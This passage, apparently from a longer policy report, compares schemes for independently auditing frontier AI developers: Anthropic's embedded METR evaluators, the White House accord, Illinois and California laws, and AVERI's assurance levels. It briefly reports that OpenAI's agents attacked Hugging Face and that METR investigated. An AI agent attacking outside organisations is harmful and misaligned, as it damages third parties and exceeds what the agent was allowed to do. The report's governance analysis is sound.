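In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic started first, with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators will see information the company considers too sensitive to publish, and will share evidence and reasoned conclusions rather than the information itself. This confidential disclosure concerns risk rather than deployment deals.

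Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly dispute them without revealing the withheld text. This is close to the right of dissent described above. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article.

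Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow studies and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they may challenge. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

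A few days before these terms, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, but a company with the power to approve reports could use that power to delay embarrassing ones.

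By the standard of the Gujarat experiment, the main weakness is that Anthropic chooses its evaluators. Several evaluators chosen by one party provide less protection than the same number chosen by different parties, even if each is honest. METR has a reputation to lose, and its right to publish makes it harder to control than a consultant who needs permission to publish. Anthropic's criteria also exclude evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, and nobody outside the company could replace METR or insist on keeping it.

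Reviewers can also depend on developers financially in subtler ways. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators worked with a model from the same family as the attackers. There is no sign that this changed METR's conclusions, but an investigator without a large budget would have needed free access from OpenAI to do the same work.

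Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because a regulator appoints those inspectors and the bank can't remove them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get rotating teams, while six people will struggle even to read what a frontier developer produces. Krell may have a commercial interest, since his company sells security services, but six people could plausibly miss things.

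METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. For deployment deals, the restriction on customer data matters most. Customer data certainly includes what the ministry's officials type into the assistant, but it is unclear whether it includes the contract. A lawyer's advice on the side letter would probably be privileged. METR might still notice a training run for the ministry's version in Anthropic's internal systems and ask what it was for. But if the work took place on a classified network, access to ordinary company systems would not be enough to find it.

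OpenAI has promised a similar scheme but apparently had not begun one by mid-October. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, in which, by Anthropic's account, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and the companies choose their own partners. Anthropic can cite its work with METR to show that it is keeping the pledge, but a company that hired a consultant to write a private report could presumably claim to have kept it too.

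### Illinois and California

Illinois has gone furthest in making audits compulsory. Its SB 315, signed on 7 July 2026, requires annual audits of large developers from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication. But the developer hires the auditor, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). This was the central problem in Gujarat. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company above the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, the higher penalty is at most 0.6% of revenue.

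The audits examine the risks of models and the measures against them, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but people agree much less about how to audit a language model. An auditor might review Term A if the lower refusal rate weakened protection against a catastrophic risk. Terms B and C would probably be irrelevant to the audit.

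Illinois also protects the developers' employees. Each large developer must run an anonymous internal channel for complaints, give the complainant monthly updates and send its officers and directors a quarterly summary. An engineer who reported Term C this way might be reporting it to the executives who had agreed to it. But employees can also bypass the company by calling a hotline run by the state's attorney general. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

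California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, neither of which requires a developer to hire one. Under SB 813, the state will draw up criteria by January 2028 and then designate "independent verification organizations". According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), such an organisation may charge the developer it assesses market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but a developer can still hire a more lenient organisation the next year, which is how auditors in Gujarat could profit from a reputation for leniency.

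The organisations must report to the state and the legislature once a year on their methods and on changes in their funding. They can redact trade secrets and security information if they describe the reason, and must keep the full version for five years. The law does not require these reports to include findings about particular developers. A developer has one incentive to take part, because a court can consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm caused by the developer's model, though the audit does not settle the case. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

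AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may assess whether a developer's internal controls comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes the final text and earlier drafts, which show how one safeguard became weaker. The first drafts banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bans the individuals involved from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. It still bars people from an audit if they worked on its subject for the developer in the previous 12 months, and it bars auditors from assessing systems they helped to build.

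The auditor's report goes to the developer. It must list any gaps in the evidence or access, which would be useful for the public to know, but the law does not require the developer to publish the report. Auditors may not punish employees who tell the attorney general or the labour commissioner that the auditor has broken these rules. This would protect an analyst who told them that a superior had falsified a report, but not necessarily one who revealed a ministry's side letter. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead of the law's.

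The register would not be cheap. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) relays an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version. The upper figure equals the entire budget of CAISSI, the federal unit that tests models, although the register would not do any testing.

### AVERI's levels of assurance

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits, has focused on how much an audit can prove. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 proposal discussed earlier, sets out four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checks meant to withstand deliberate deception. These levels would make it harder for a ministry to present a brief inspection as a thorough one. A reviewer at the lowest level might have to take the developer's word that no side letter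 exists, while one at the highest level should be able to test that claim.

The levels alone do not determine who appoints or pays the auditor. A captured auditor could claim a high level without doing the work, so someone would also have to audit the auditors. No developer has to adopt the levels, but under SB 813 California's officials must consider existing standards from auditors and independent experts, which could bring AVERI's ideas into the state's criteria.

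| Scheme | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who may publish | Are customer contracts covered? | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic provides offices and equipment, but excludes evaluators who depend on it financially | METR, subject to narrow redactions; the lowest tier needs permission | Customer data is off limits; contract terms are a grey area | METR had begun by mid-October |
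| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Presumably OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Promised |
| White House accord | Each company | Presumably the company | Unclear | Apparently not | Six companies have signed |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | Presumably the developer | The developer publishes a summary | Only where they affect the risks or duties under audit | Audits start in 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer may pay market rates | The auditor reports on its methods, not necessarily its findings | Not specifically | Criteria due by January 2028 |
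| California's AB 1405 | The developer | The developer may pay a reasonable fee | The report goes to the developer | Only where they affect compliance with state law | Register due by January 2029 |
| AVERI's levels | Left open | Left open | Left open | A deeper audit could reach them | A proposal |

Extending the Illinois audits to deals would be fairly cheap. The state could require developers to give the auditor a list of every agreement that changes a model's safeguards or instructions for one customer, and the auditor could compare a sample of the list with training records. The developer would still choose the auditor, and a federal agency might refuse to let a state auditor see a classified contract. But an executive who left the ministry's side letter off the list would have made a false statement to an auditor, which is riskier than not mentioning the letter when no one has asked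 about such agreements.
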